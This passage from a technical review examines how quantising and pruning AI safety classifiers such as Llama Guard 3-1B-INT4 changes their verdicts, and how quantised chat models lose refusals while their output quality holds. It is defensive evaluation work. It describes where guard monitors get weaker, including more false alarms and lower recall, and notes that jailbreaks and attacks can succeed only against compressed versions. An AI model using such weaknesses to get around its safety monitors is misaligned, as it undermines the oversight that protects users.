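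| C | −0.03 | 0.493 | +0.05 | 0.02 | 0.505 | Passed, then blocked |
| D | −2.50 | 0.076 | +0.05 | −2.45 | 0.079 | Passed both times |

The classifier catches two of the four texts both before and after rounding, so its recall stays at 50%, but its verdicts on two of them change.

Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, turned this into a formula. If m is the distance between a score and the decision boundary, and ν is the standard deviation of the shifts that rounding causes, then

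P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / ν)

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal random number is below x. With ν = 0.06, text B has about a 25% chance of flipping. A text 0.12 from the threshold has a 2% chance, and text A has almost no chance.

The formula was tested on reward models, which score answers so that a developer can pick the better one. Across 30 combinations of model and 4-bit quantisation method, at least 89% of the decisions that changed were within 2ν of the boundary. In one model with a billion parameters, 119 of 2,985 decisions changed, but accuracy fell by only 0.03 percentage points because 60 decisions became wrong and 59 became right. About 25% of decisions were within 2ν of the boundary at 0.6 billion parameters, compared with 7% at 8 billion, which suggests that quantisation may change more decisions in small safety classifiers than in large ones.

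The formula was less accurate for models that compare the scores of two verdict words. It predicted too few flips in two of six tests, because some fairly confident verdicts also changed. Llama Guard chooses between "safe" and "unsafe" in much the same way, so the formula may also predict too few flips for guards of its type.

Flips tend to cancel out partly because wrong answers are usually closer calls than right ones. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found that compressed language models generally changed their wrong answers at least one and a half times as often as their right ones on a multiple-choice test. The models had more right answers to start with, so the gains and losses were roughly equal.

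If rounding shifts most scores in the same direction, an operator can correct for it by choosing a new threshold for the compressed model, but this can't undo shifts that go in different directions for different texts.

### Removing parts of the network

Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero. It saves time only if the software or chip can skip the zeros, as the survey *Large Models for Small Devices* (2026) points out. Structured pruning removes whole layers or neurons, leaving a smaller ordinary network that runs faster on any software.

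Removing a layer from a model usually changes its decisions more than quantising it does. When Khan and Tiwari shrank their encoder to about 600 megabytes, the best quantisation method changed 1.5% of its decisions, compared with 11.9% for the best layer removal.

Developers therefore retrain a model after pruning it. Khan and Tiwari removed 12 layers and trained the shortened encoder to copy the original. Retraining reduced the share of decisions that differed from the original encoder's. This share fell from 44% to 9% on texts like the training data, but only from 62% to 45% on questions from public benchmarks. The original encoder was close to guessing on the benchmark questions, so many of its answers were probably borderline. Still, a developer who checks a retrained model only on data like its training data could miss much of the damage.

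The usual measures of quality can also miss a loss of safety. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) reports that Wanda, an unstructured pruning method, was the best of those tested at preserving a model's ability to predict text but the worst at preserving its safety.

### Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4, step by step

Meta's 440-megabyte safety classifier for phones combines all of these techniques. Fedorov and colleagues started from Llama 3.2 1B, a general language model not yet trained as a classifier.

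**Blocks.** The model has 16 blocks, and each one updates a list of numbers for every token. To find the blocks that matter least, the team compared each block's input with its output:

similarity = E[ (x_in · x_out) / (‖x_in‖ ‖x_out‖) ]

Here E is the average over training texts. A similarity near 1 means that the block barely changes the direction of its input, so the model can probably do without it. Fedorov and colleagues write the reverse, that blocks with low similarity make small updates and can be removed. This is presumably a mistake in the write-up, since the method they cite removes the layers that change their input the least. They kept 12 blocks.

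**Neurons.** Inside each block, they measured the average squared activation of each neuron, E[h_k²], and kept 6,400 of 8,192.

The linear layers hold most of the weights. The team stored these weights in 4 bits, with one step size for each group of 256, and simulated the rounding during training. The step size is the largest weight in the group divided by 7.5. If the largest weight is 1, then 0.30 becomes 0.267 and the largest weight becomes 0.933, because the range stops at 7 steps. The activations entering each layer change with every text, so the software rounds them to 8 bits as the model runs, with a new step size for each token.

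The embedding table, which turns each token into numbers, held 23% of the pruned model's weights. Rounding these weights to 4 bits hardly changed accuracy, so the team did not simulate the rounding during training. Each group of 32 weights has its own step size for rounding.

Llama 3.2 can output about 128,000 tokens, but a Llama Guard verdict uses only 20: "safe", "unsafe", the numbers 1 to 14, the letter S, a comma, a line break and an end marker. The team deleted the output weights for all the others, which reduced that layer from 262.6 million weights to 40,960 without changing the scores of the remaining tokens. The guard also can no longer chat with the user instead of classifying the text, which Granite Guardian 3.2 did in about 11% of cases in Young's tests.

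Distillation trained the pruned model to match the token probabilities of a larger safety classifier. Fedorov and colleagues name this teacher as Llama Guard 2 in their introduction and as Llama Guard 3 8B in their description of the method. It was almost certainly Llama Guard 3 8B, because Meta also names it on the pruned model's public description page. On Meta's internal test, distillation raised F1 by 1.3 points over ordinary fine-tuning.

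| Stage | Weights | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B in 16-bit numbers | 1.5 billion | 2.8 GB |
| After removing blocks and neurons | 1.12 billion | 2.1 GB |
| Linear layers in 4 bits | 1.12 billion | 0.9 GB |
| Embedding table in 4 bits | 1.12 billion | 0.5 GB |
| Output layer cut to 20 tokens | 0.86 billion | 0.44 GB |

The last weight count is calculated from the size of the deleted layer. Quantisation accounted for most of the size reduction, shrinking the pruned model about fourfold.

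The sevenfold reduction partly comes from the phone software. Llama 3.2 1B normally uses the same table for input and output tokens, but the software could not share it and stored it twice. If the table counts only once, the original model takes about 2.5 GB and the reduction is between five- and sixfold.

### Scores by language

Fedorov and colleagues compared the compressed model with Llama Guard 3-1B, which is unpruned and uses 16-bit numbers. Meta's public description page, *Llama Guard 3 1B*, has a second set of results. Each cell shows F1 followed by the false-positive rate.

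| Test | 16-bit model, paper | Compressed, paper | 16-bit model, Meta's page | Compressed, Meta's page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.899 / 9.0% | 0.904 / 8.4% | 0.899 / 9.0% | 0.904 / 8.4% |
| French | 0.939 / 1.2% | 0.873 / 7.2% | 0.939 / 1.2% | 0.873 / 7.2% |
| German | 0.851 / 6.0% | 0.847 / 13.5% | 0.845 / 3.6% | 0.835 / 14.5% |
| Italian | 0.897 / 11.1% | 0.897 / 11.1% | 0.897 / 11.1% | 0.897 / 11.1% |
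| Spanish | 0.840 / 8.4% | 0.855 / 8.4% | 0.837 / 8.3% | 0.852 / 10.4% |
| Portuguese | 0.798 / 10.8% | 0.844 / 11.2% | 0.763 / 11.4% | 0.830 / 10.9% |
| Hindi | 0.815 / 8.8% | 0.782 / 10.4% | 0.680 / 5.7% | 0.564 / 11.4% |
| Vietnamese | 0.819 / 9.9% | 0.825 / 13.0% | 0.723 / 13.0% | 0.792 / 17.1% |
| Indonesian | 0.875 / 8.3% | 0.833 / 12.1% | 0.875 / 8.3% | 0.833 / 12.1% |
| Thai | not reported | not reported | 0.749 / 7.8% | 0.831 / 11.4% |
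| XSTest | not reported | not reported | 0.821 / 6.8% | 0.737 / 15.2% |

Fedorov and colleagues claim that the compressed model has a better F1 score and false-positive rate in English and in five of the eight other languages. Their results support this only for English. Outside English, the false-positive rate rose in six languages and stayed the same in two. Averaged over all nine languages, F1 fell by less than 0.01, while the false-positive rate rose from 8.2% to 10.6%.

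In German, F1 barely changed although the false-positive rate more than doubled, so the compressed model must also have caught more harmful texts. Lowering the original model's threshold would have had a similar effect, so raising the compressed model's threshold might remove some of the extra false alarms.

XSTest, the test of harmless lookalikes, shows a more serious loss. The published scores imply these counts:

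| Model | Harmful prompts caught, of 200 | Harmless prompts flagged, of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (the teacher) | 167 | 11 |
| Llama Guard 3-1B, 16-bit | 151 | 17 |
| Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 | 139 | 38 |

The compressed model caught fewer harmful prompts and flagged more than twice as many harmless ones. Changing the threshold could fix one problem only by making the other worse. These results fit Khan and Tiwari's finding that retraining restored a pruned model's performance mainly on the kind of text it had trained on.

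None of these comparisons isolates the effect of rounding. The compressed model was also pruned and distilled from a stronger teacher, and Fedorov and colleagues don't report scores for the stages in between. The compressed model's F1 in English was 0.5 points higher than the 16-bit model's, but distillation added 1.3 points, so without it the compressed model might have scored slightly lower.

### What the test set left out

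All these scores except those on XSTest come from a private Meta test set built around the MLCommons hazard list. Meta doesn't give its size, and parts of it may be small. The French false-positive rates of the four models that Meta tested are 1.2%, 3.6%, 7.2% and 15.7%, which match 1, 3, 6 and 13 false alarms among 83 harmless texts. If the French set had only 83 harmless texts, the rise from 1.2% to 7.2% is five extra false alarms.

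The two sets of results also differ. The compressed model's F1 in Hindi is 0.782 in the paper and 0.564 on Meta's page, and Meta does not explain why.

Fedorov and colleagues warn that jailbreaks and prompt injection may get past the guard, but they report no tests of either. They also give no results by type of harm and no recall at a strict false-positive rate. Although the averages were stable, they don't report how many individual verdicts changed.

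### Compact classifiers since 2024

Some later guards also began as larger models. IBM made Granite Guardian 3.2 5B by pruning an 8-billion-parameter guard in several rounds and retraining it on its original training data after each round. The pruning removed about 30% of the parameters, according to IBM's *Granite Guardian 3.2 5B*.

Meta made Llama Guard 4 by pruning a larger model more drastically, although the result is still too large for a phone. The original model, Llama 4 Scout, has layers with one shared group of weights and sixteen specialised groups, and a router sends each token to one of the specialised groups. *Llama Guard 4 12B* describes how Meta deleted the sixteen specialised groups and the router, kept the shared group, and trained the remaining model as a classifier. On Meta's internal English test, the classifier caught 69% of harmful responses and wrongly flagged 11%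 of harmless ones. Its F1 was 8 points higher than Llama Guard 3 8B's.

Most of the smallest classifiers instead start from small models, often encoders. Encoders don't need their output vocabulary cut, because they produce only a few scores. All the sizes below except the first are calculated from parameter counts.

| Classifier | Year | How it became small | Parameters | Size of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
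| Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 | 2024 | Pruning and 4-bit weights | 0.86B | 440 MB |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 | 2025 | Pruning and retraining | 5.8B | 11.6 GB at 16 bits |
| Qwen3Guard, smallest | 2025 | Small decoder | 0.6B | 1.2 GB at 16 bits |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 2025 | Small encoder | 22M | 44 MB at 16 bits |
| LeanGuard | 2026 | Small encoder | 395M | 790 MB at 16 bits |
| Larger encoder of da Cruz Filho and colleagues | 2026 | Small encoder, distilled | 66M | 132 MB at 16 bits |

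LeanGuard has less than half as many parameters as Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4, but it takes up more space when its weights are stored in 16 bits. Na released LeanGuard in a format meant for use on devices, and storing the weights in 8 bits would shrink it to about 400 megabytes.

The 22-million-parameter version of Prompt Guard 2 stops slightly fewer attacks than the 86-million-parameter version, according to Meta's *Prompt Guard*. Meta recommends the smaller version for English text on limited hardware because it trained only the larger one on attacks in other languages.

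*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes LEG, a family of guards that also explain their verdicts. The smallest takes 7.8 milliseconds per prompt and uses 1.0 gigabyte of memory, and the largest takes 14.6 milliseconds and uses 3.1 gigabytes. Those figures come from an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre chip, so they are a poor guide to speed on a phone.

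## Safety behaviour after quantisation

Whether a quantised classifier still detects harm is a separate question from whether a quantised chat model still refuses harmful requests. Researchers have studied refusals much more than detection, and only some of their findings on chat models should apply to classifiers.

### Quantised classifiers

Da Cruz Filho and colleagues found that their half-billion-parameter student model did worse after they quantised its weights to 8 bits. On their reference set, its F1 across the seven harm categories fell from 0.503 to 0.467, just below the 95% interval for the full-precision score. They think rounding pushed borderline verdicts across the fixed threshold, but they did not report how many verdicts changed.

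If all seven categories lost about the same amount, the 8-bit student misclassified a net 40 to 50 more prompts, or about 4% of the set. It may still have blocked some of them, because this F1 also counts a harmful prompt as an error if the model puts it in the wrong category.

The team converted the student for llama.cpp, a program that runs language models on ordinary processors, and then rounded its weights, so both the software and the number of bits changed. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) measured the effect of each kind of change. It tested two Cloudflare models that pick one option from a fixed list, much as a classifier does, although neither is a safety classifier. The table shows the share of 2,400 decisions that changed.

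| Change | 9 billion parameters | 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting llama.cpp with the same 16-bit model | 0% | 0% |
| Moving the 16-bit model to llama.cpp | 0.25% | 0.67% |
| Rounding to 8 bits in llama.cpp | 0.88% | 1.04% |
| Rounding to 4 bits in llama.cpp | 5.79% | 3.50% |

The change of software and the 8-bit rounding each had a much smaller effect here than a 4% loss. The student may be more sensitive to these changes because it is far smaller, and small models tend to have more borderline verdicts. The conversion may also have introduced an error. Running the unrounded student in llama.cpp would help separate these explanations.

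The student's published latency of 128 milliseconds is for its 8-bit version, but its false-positive rate of 3.8% is for the full-precision version. The 8-bit version scores 0.467, below the 0.500 of the 66-million-parameter encoder, which answers about five times faster. The teacher that labelled the training data ran in 4 bits, so the students may also have learned some of its rounding errors.

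Llama Guard 4, a larger guard with 12 billion parameters, lost very little performance after quantisation. Red Hat AI made a 4-bit version and tested it, along with an 8-bit version, on 39 public datasets. The XSTest counts in the table are calculated from the published scores.

| Version | Mean recall | Mean F1 | XSTest: harmful caught, of 200 | XSTest: harmless flagged, of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
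| 16-bit | 0.571 | 0.671 | 156 | 18 |
| 8-bit | 0.568 | 0.669 | 156 | 17 |
| 4-bit | 0.563 | 0.665 | 153 | 15 |

At 4 bits, recall fell on 28 of the 39 datasets and rose on eight. The largest drop was on a set of stereotypes, from 0.419 to 0.370. The 4-bit version also flagged slightly fewer harmless XSTest prompts, so its scores may have shifted slightly towards "safe". Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 lost much more on XSTest, but it is a much smaller model and Meta had also pruned it. Red Hat AI did not publish false-positive rates.

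In *Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B*, İSKİ, Istanbul's water utility, describes quantising a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard model to 4 bits so that it could share a graphics card with a chat model. Quantisation shrank the weights from 8.05 to 2.67 gigabytes. On 200 texts from BeaverTails, F1 was 84.3% at 4 bits and 83.3% at 16 bits, a difference that İSKİ treats as noise.

The published scores imply that the sample had 126 harmful texts and 74 harmless ones. The 4-bit guard caught 99 of the harmful texts and the original caught 97, and each flagged 10 harmless ones. Recall measured on 126 texts is uncertain by about seven points either way, so this test could easily miss a loss of a few points. The test also can't measure performance at a 1% false-positive rate, because a single false alarm among 74 texts is a rate of 1.4%. İSKİ ran the 4-bit guard on 1,000 texts too, but published no scores for the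 original on that set.

### Refusals in quantised chat models

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tests an assumption developers sometimes make, that a quantised chat model is still safe if it still writes good answers. It compares 45 quantised versions of six models with their originals. The models come from four families and have about 1 to 7 billion parameters. Of the quantised versions, 34 use GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, at roughly 2 to 8 bits. The other 11 use AWQ or GPTQ, two 4-bit methods that run sample texts through the model to decide how to round its weights.

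Kadadekar measured quality by comparing answers with reference answers and scoring their coherence. The safety tests covered refusals of harmful requests, truthfulness, bias, and how much jailbreaks increased harmful answers. In nine versions, refusals fell by at least 10 percentage points while the main quality score fell by less than two points or rose. A tenth version narrowly missed the two-point quality limit.

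| Model | Format | Change in quality score | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GGUF, about 3 bits | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GGUF, about 2 bits | +2.4 | −12.3 |
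| Mistral 7B | GGUF, about 2 bits (the near miss) | −2.1 | −11.4 |

This list includes seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions but none of the GGUF versions at 4 bits or more. A developer can therefore infer little from the number of bits without knowing the quantisation method. Pooling the models would also be misleading. Kadadekar paired each quality measure with each safety measure, and in all 36 pairs the two rose together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others.

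Google's Gemma 3 labelled the answers. As a check, Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 of them and agreed with Gemma on 89.9%, and all ten cases stayed on the list. Both judges are language models, so they could make the same mistakes.

The size of the falls in refusals is less certain. The refusal figures in the table seem to come from matching stock refusal phrases, because they are larger than the changes Kadadekar reports from Gemma's labels. By those labels, refusals changed by at most 51.4 points in any GPTQ version and 8.2 points in any 3-bit GGUF version. The 3-bit GGUF case would then be below the 10-point cutoff, although the largest falls would still be very large.

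Kadadekar also looked for warning signs inside the models, using four measurements on the 17 versions whose internals were accessible:

- how uncertain the model was about its first word
- whether the direction in its activations associated with refusal had moved
- whether its confidence had drifted
- how much rounding error fell on neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts

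None of these measures distinguished the dangerous versions from the safe ones. The refusal direction barely changed in any version, even those that had lost most of their refusals. The safety-related neurons had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this was true of the safe versions too.

The wording of refusals was a better guide. Models that had lost refusals tended to begin their remaining refusals in more varied ways. An index built from four such features flagged all ten cases and put 23 of the 45 versions in a low-risk group. Kadadekar tuned the index on those same versions, so it may work less well on others.

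### Effects in both directions

Quantisation can also make a model refuse more. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested eight chat models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters on 520 harmful requests. SmolLM2-1.7B, the largest, answered a smaller share of them at 8 bits (down 10.2 percentage points) and a larger share at 4 bits (up 18.5 points). Quantising to 4 bits significantly reduced refusals in four of the eight models and increased them in none.

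Other studies also find mixed effects at 4 bits:

- Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, found that refusals of harmful requests rose slightly in four of six models and stayed at zero in the other two. The largest rise was from 75.4% to 78.9%.
- *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.2 3B refused more harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, while Qwen3-4B refused fewer.
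- *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports that AWQ raised the share of safe answers from 92.9% to 93.7% for Gemma 7B and lowered it from 83.3% to 80.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. Both changes are within the variation between runs.
- *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5 7B lost only 1.7% on medical exam questions but 17.8% in its refusals of harmful medical requests.

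The effect of quantisation on refusals can depend heavily on the method. Llama 3.2 1B's refusals fell by only 0.4 points in the 4-bit format that Abbas and colleagues used, but by more than 60 points in Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ versions. Faults in those particular versions could explain part of the difference.

Refusal detectors can also distort the result. Suppose that a model truly refuses a share π of harmful requests, and that a detector recognises a share s of refusals and correctly passes a share c of other answers. The measured refusal rate is

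m = s · π + (1 − c) · (1 − π)

Abbas and colleagues show that the measured change from the original model (f) to the quantised one (q) is

m_q − m_f = (s_f + c_f − 1)(π_q − π_f) + (s_q − s_f) · π_q − (c_q − c_f)(1 − π_q)

The first term is the real change, reduced by the detector's ordinary errors. The other two are nonzero only if the detector's error rates change on the quantised model. For example, if a model refuses 70% of requests both before and after quantisation, but phrases its refusals differently afterwards so that the detector recognises 80% of them instead of 90%, the measured refusal rate falls from 63% to 56% although the true rate is still 70%.

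A common keyword detector missed refusals containing a curly apostrophe. After correcting the detector, Abbas and colleagues measured a 4.7-point fall in refusals at 4 bits. Calibrating against human labels reduced the estimated fall to 3.6 points and gave a 2.6-point rise in harmful answers. The human labels are themselves uncertain, since the two annotators often disagreed before settling on a final label.

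Refusal tests can also miss changes in other behaviour. In *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, Ferrara (2026) found that quantised models still passed standard refusal checks but volunteered stereotypes in about a quarter of their answers to open questions. Ferrara is less sure that more compression makes this worse, because the trend depended on which model judged the answers.

### What should carry over to classifiers

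A classifier's job is to detect harm, so it has no separate writing quality that could stay high while its safety falls. An average can still hide a loss, as it did for Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4. The rounding method should also matter for classifiers, as it does for chat models, because AWQ and GPTQ round the weights of both in the same way.

The drop in refusals seen in quantised chat models may not carry over to safety classifiers. Red Hat AI used GPTQ for its 4-bit Llama Guard 4 and lost less than one point of mean recall, while GPTQ cut refusals by 12 to 68 points in four of Kadadekar's chat models. These results come from different models and tests, but there are reasons to expect classifiers to be less affected. A chat model has to choose between refusing and its general tendency to help, then write a whole answer consistent with that choice, whereas a label-only classifier is trained for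 one decision and produces one score.

Prosvirnin and colleagues offer some evidence that quantisation weakens a model's ability to recognise harm less than its ability to act on that recognition. They estimated which words each layer of a chat model was ready to produce before the model answered, and counted those related to danger. They used the area under the ROC curve to score how well this count separated 313 harmful prompts from 320 similar but harmless ones. At 8 bits, the score changed by at most 0.011 in any model. At 4 bits, it hardly changed in four of the six models, but fell from 0.895 to about 0.854 in the smallest, which has 1.7 billion parameters, more than many safety classifiers have.

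If quantisation makes a classifier more likely to label content "safe", an operator can compensate by lowering the threshold for flagging content, but no single setting makes a chat model less likely to help with harmful requests.

These advantages are weaker for a classifier that writes out its reasoning. It generates hundreds of tokens before its verdict, and rounding can change any of them, so it may behave more like a chat model. Its scores also cluster near 0 and 1, as described earlier, which leaves little room to adjust the threshold. Operators should also retest linear probes after quantising the chat model, because quantisation changes the activations that the probes read, even if the probes' own weights have not changed.

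### Retesting a compressed classifier

Ferrara argues that an evaluation is valid only for the exact version tested. The operator should therefore test the compressed file in the software that will run it, with the same settings, including how texts are batched. Abbas and colleagues found that an 8-bit chat model's answers depended on which other texts it processed at the same time. In six models, rearranging the batches changed 57% to 119% as many answers as 8-bit rounding did. Testing the uncompressed classifier in the new software too shows which changes the software causes.

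Next, the operator runs the compressed classifier on harmless texts from real traffic and sets a new threshold to meet the chosen false-positive rate α. With 10,000 harmless texts and a limit of 1%, the measured rate is uncertain by about 0.2 percentage points. For a decoder, the score is the probability of "unsafe".

Both versions then classify the same harmful texts, each at its own threshold for α. If the original alone catches b of the n texts and the compressed version alone catches c, then

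change in recall = (c − b) / n

margin of error ≈ 1.96 × √(b + c) / n

The invented example below uses 2,000 harmful texts and a 1% limit.

| Version | Threshold | False-positive rate | Harmful texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 1.0% | 1,600 |
| Compressed, old threshold | 0.50 | 0.5% | 1,480 |
| Compressed, new threshold | 0.41 | 1.0% | 1,560 |

At the old threshold, recall seems to have fallen by six points, but four of those points come from a shift in the scores. If the original alone catches 70 texts and the compressed version alone catches 30, the remaining loss is 2 points, with a margin of error of about 1 point.

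A new threshold can't recover those last two points, because the compressed classifier ranks harmful texts above harmless ones less reliably. Accuracy at one threshold may not reflect this loss. In *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models* (2026), one 8-bit image classifier lost only 1% to 2% of its accuracy but about 8% of its area under the ROC curve. If the loss is too large, the operator can use more bits, give smaller groups of weights their own step size, or simulate the rounding during training.

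The operator should then rerun the edge cases at the new threshold and report separate results for harmless texts that resemble harmful ones, each language, each category of harm, and long texts.

The last part of the retest uses attacks that appear in neither the training data nor any sample texts used to choose the rounding. Replaying attacks collected against the original classifier is a start, but it could miss weaknesses that only the compressed version has. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) found attacks on a chat model that failed against the full-precision version but succeeded against quantised ones. New attackers therefore need to work directly on the compressed classifier.

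No published study appears to have measured how well a quantised safety classifier handles unseen attacks. İSKİ came closest, with a set of 24 English and Turkish scenarios. On a Turkish jailbreak prompt, the 4-bit format it released gave the same "unsafe" verdict as the original model, while NF4, another 4-bit format, gave "controversial" in all three configurations tested. An operator who blocks controversial text would still have stopped that prompt, and one prompt is too few to show which format resists attacks better.
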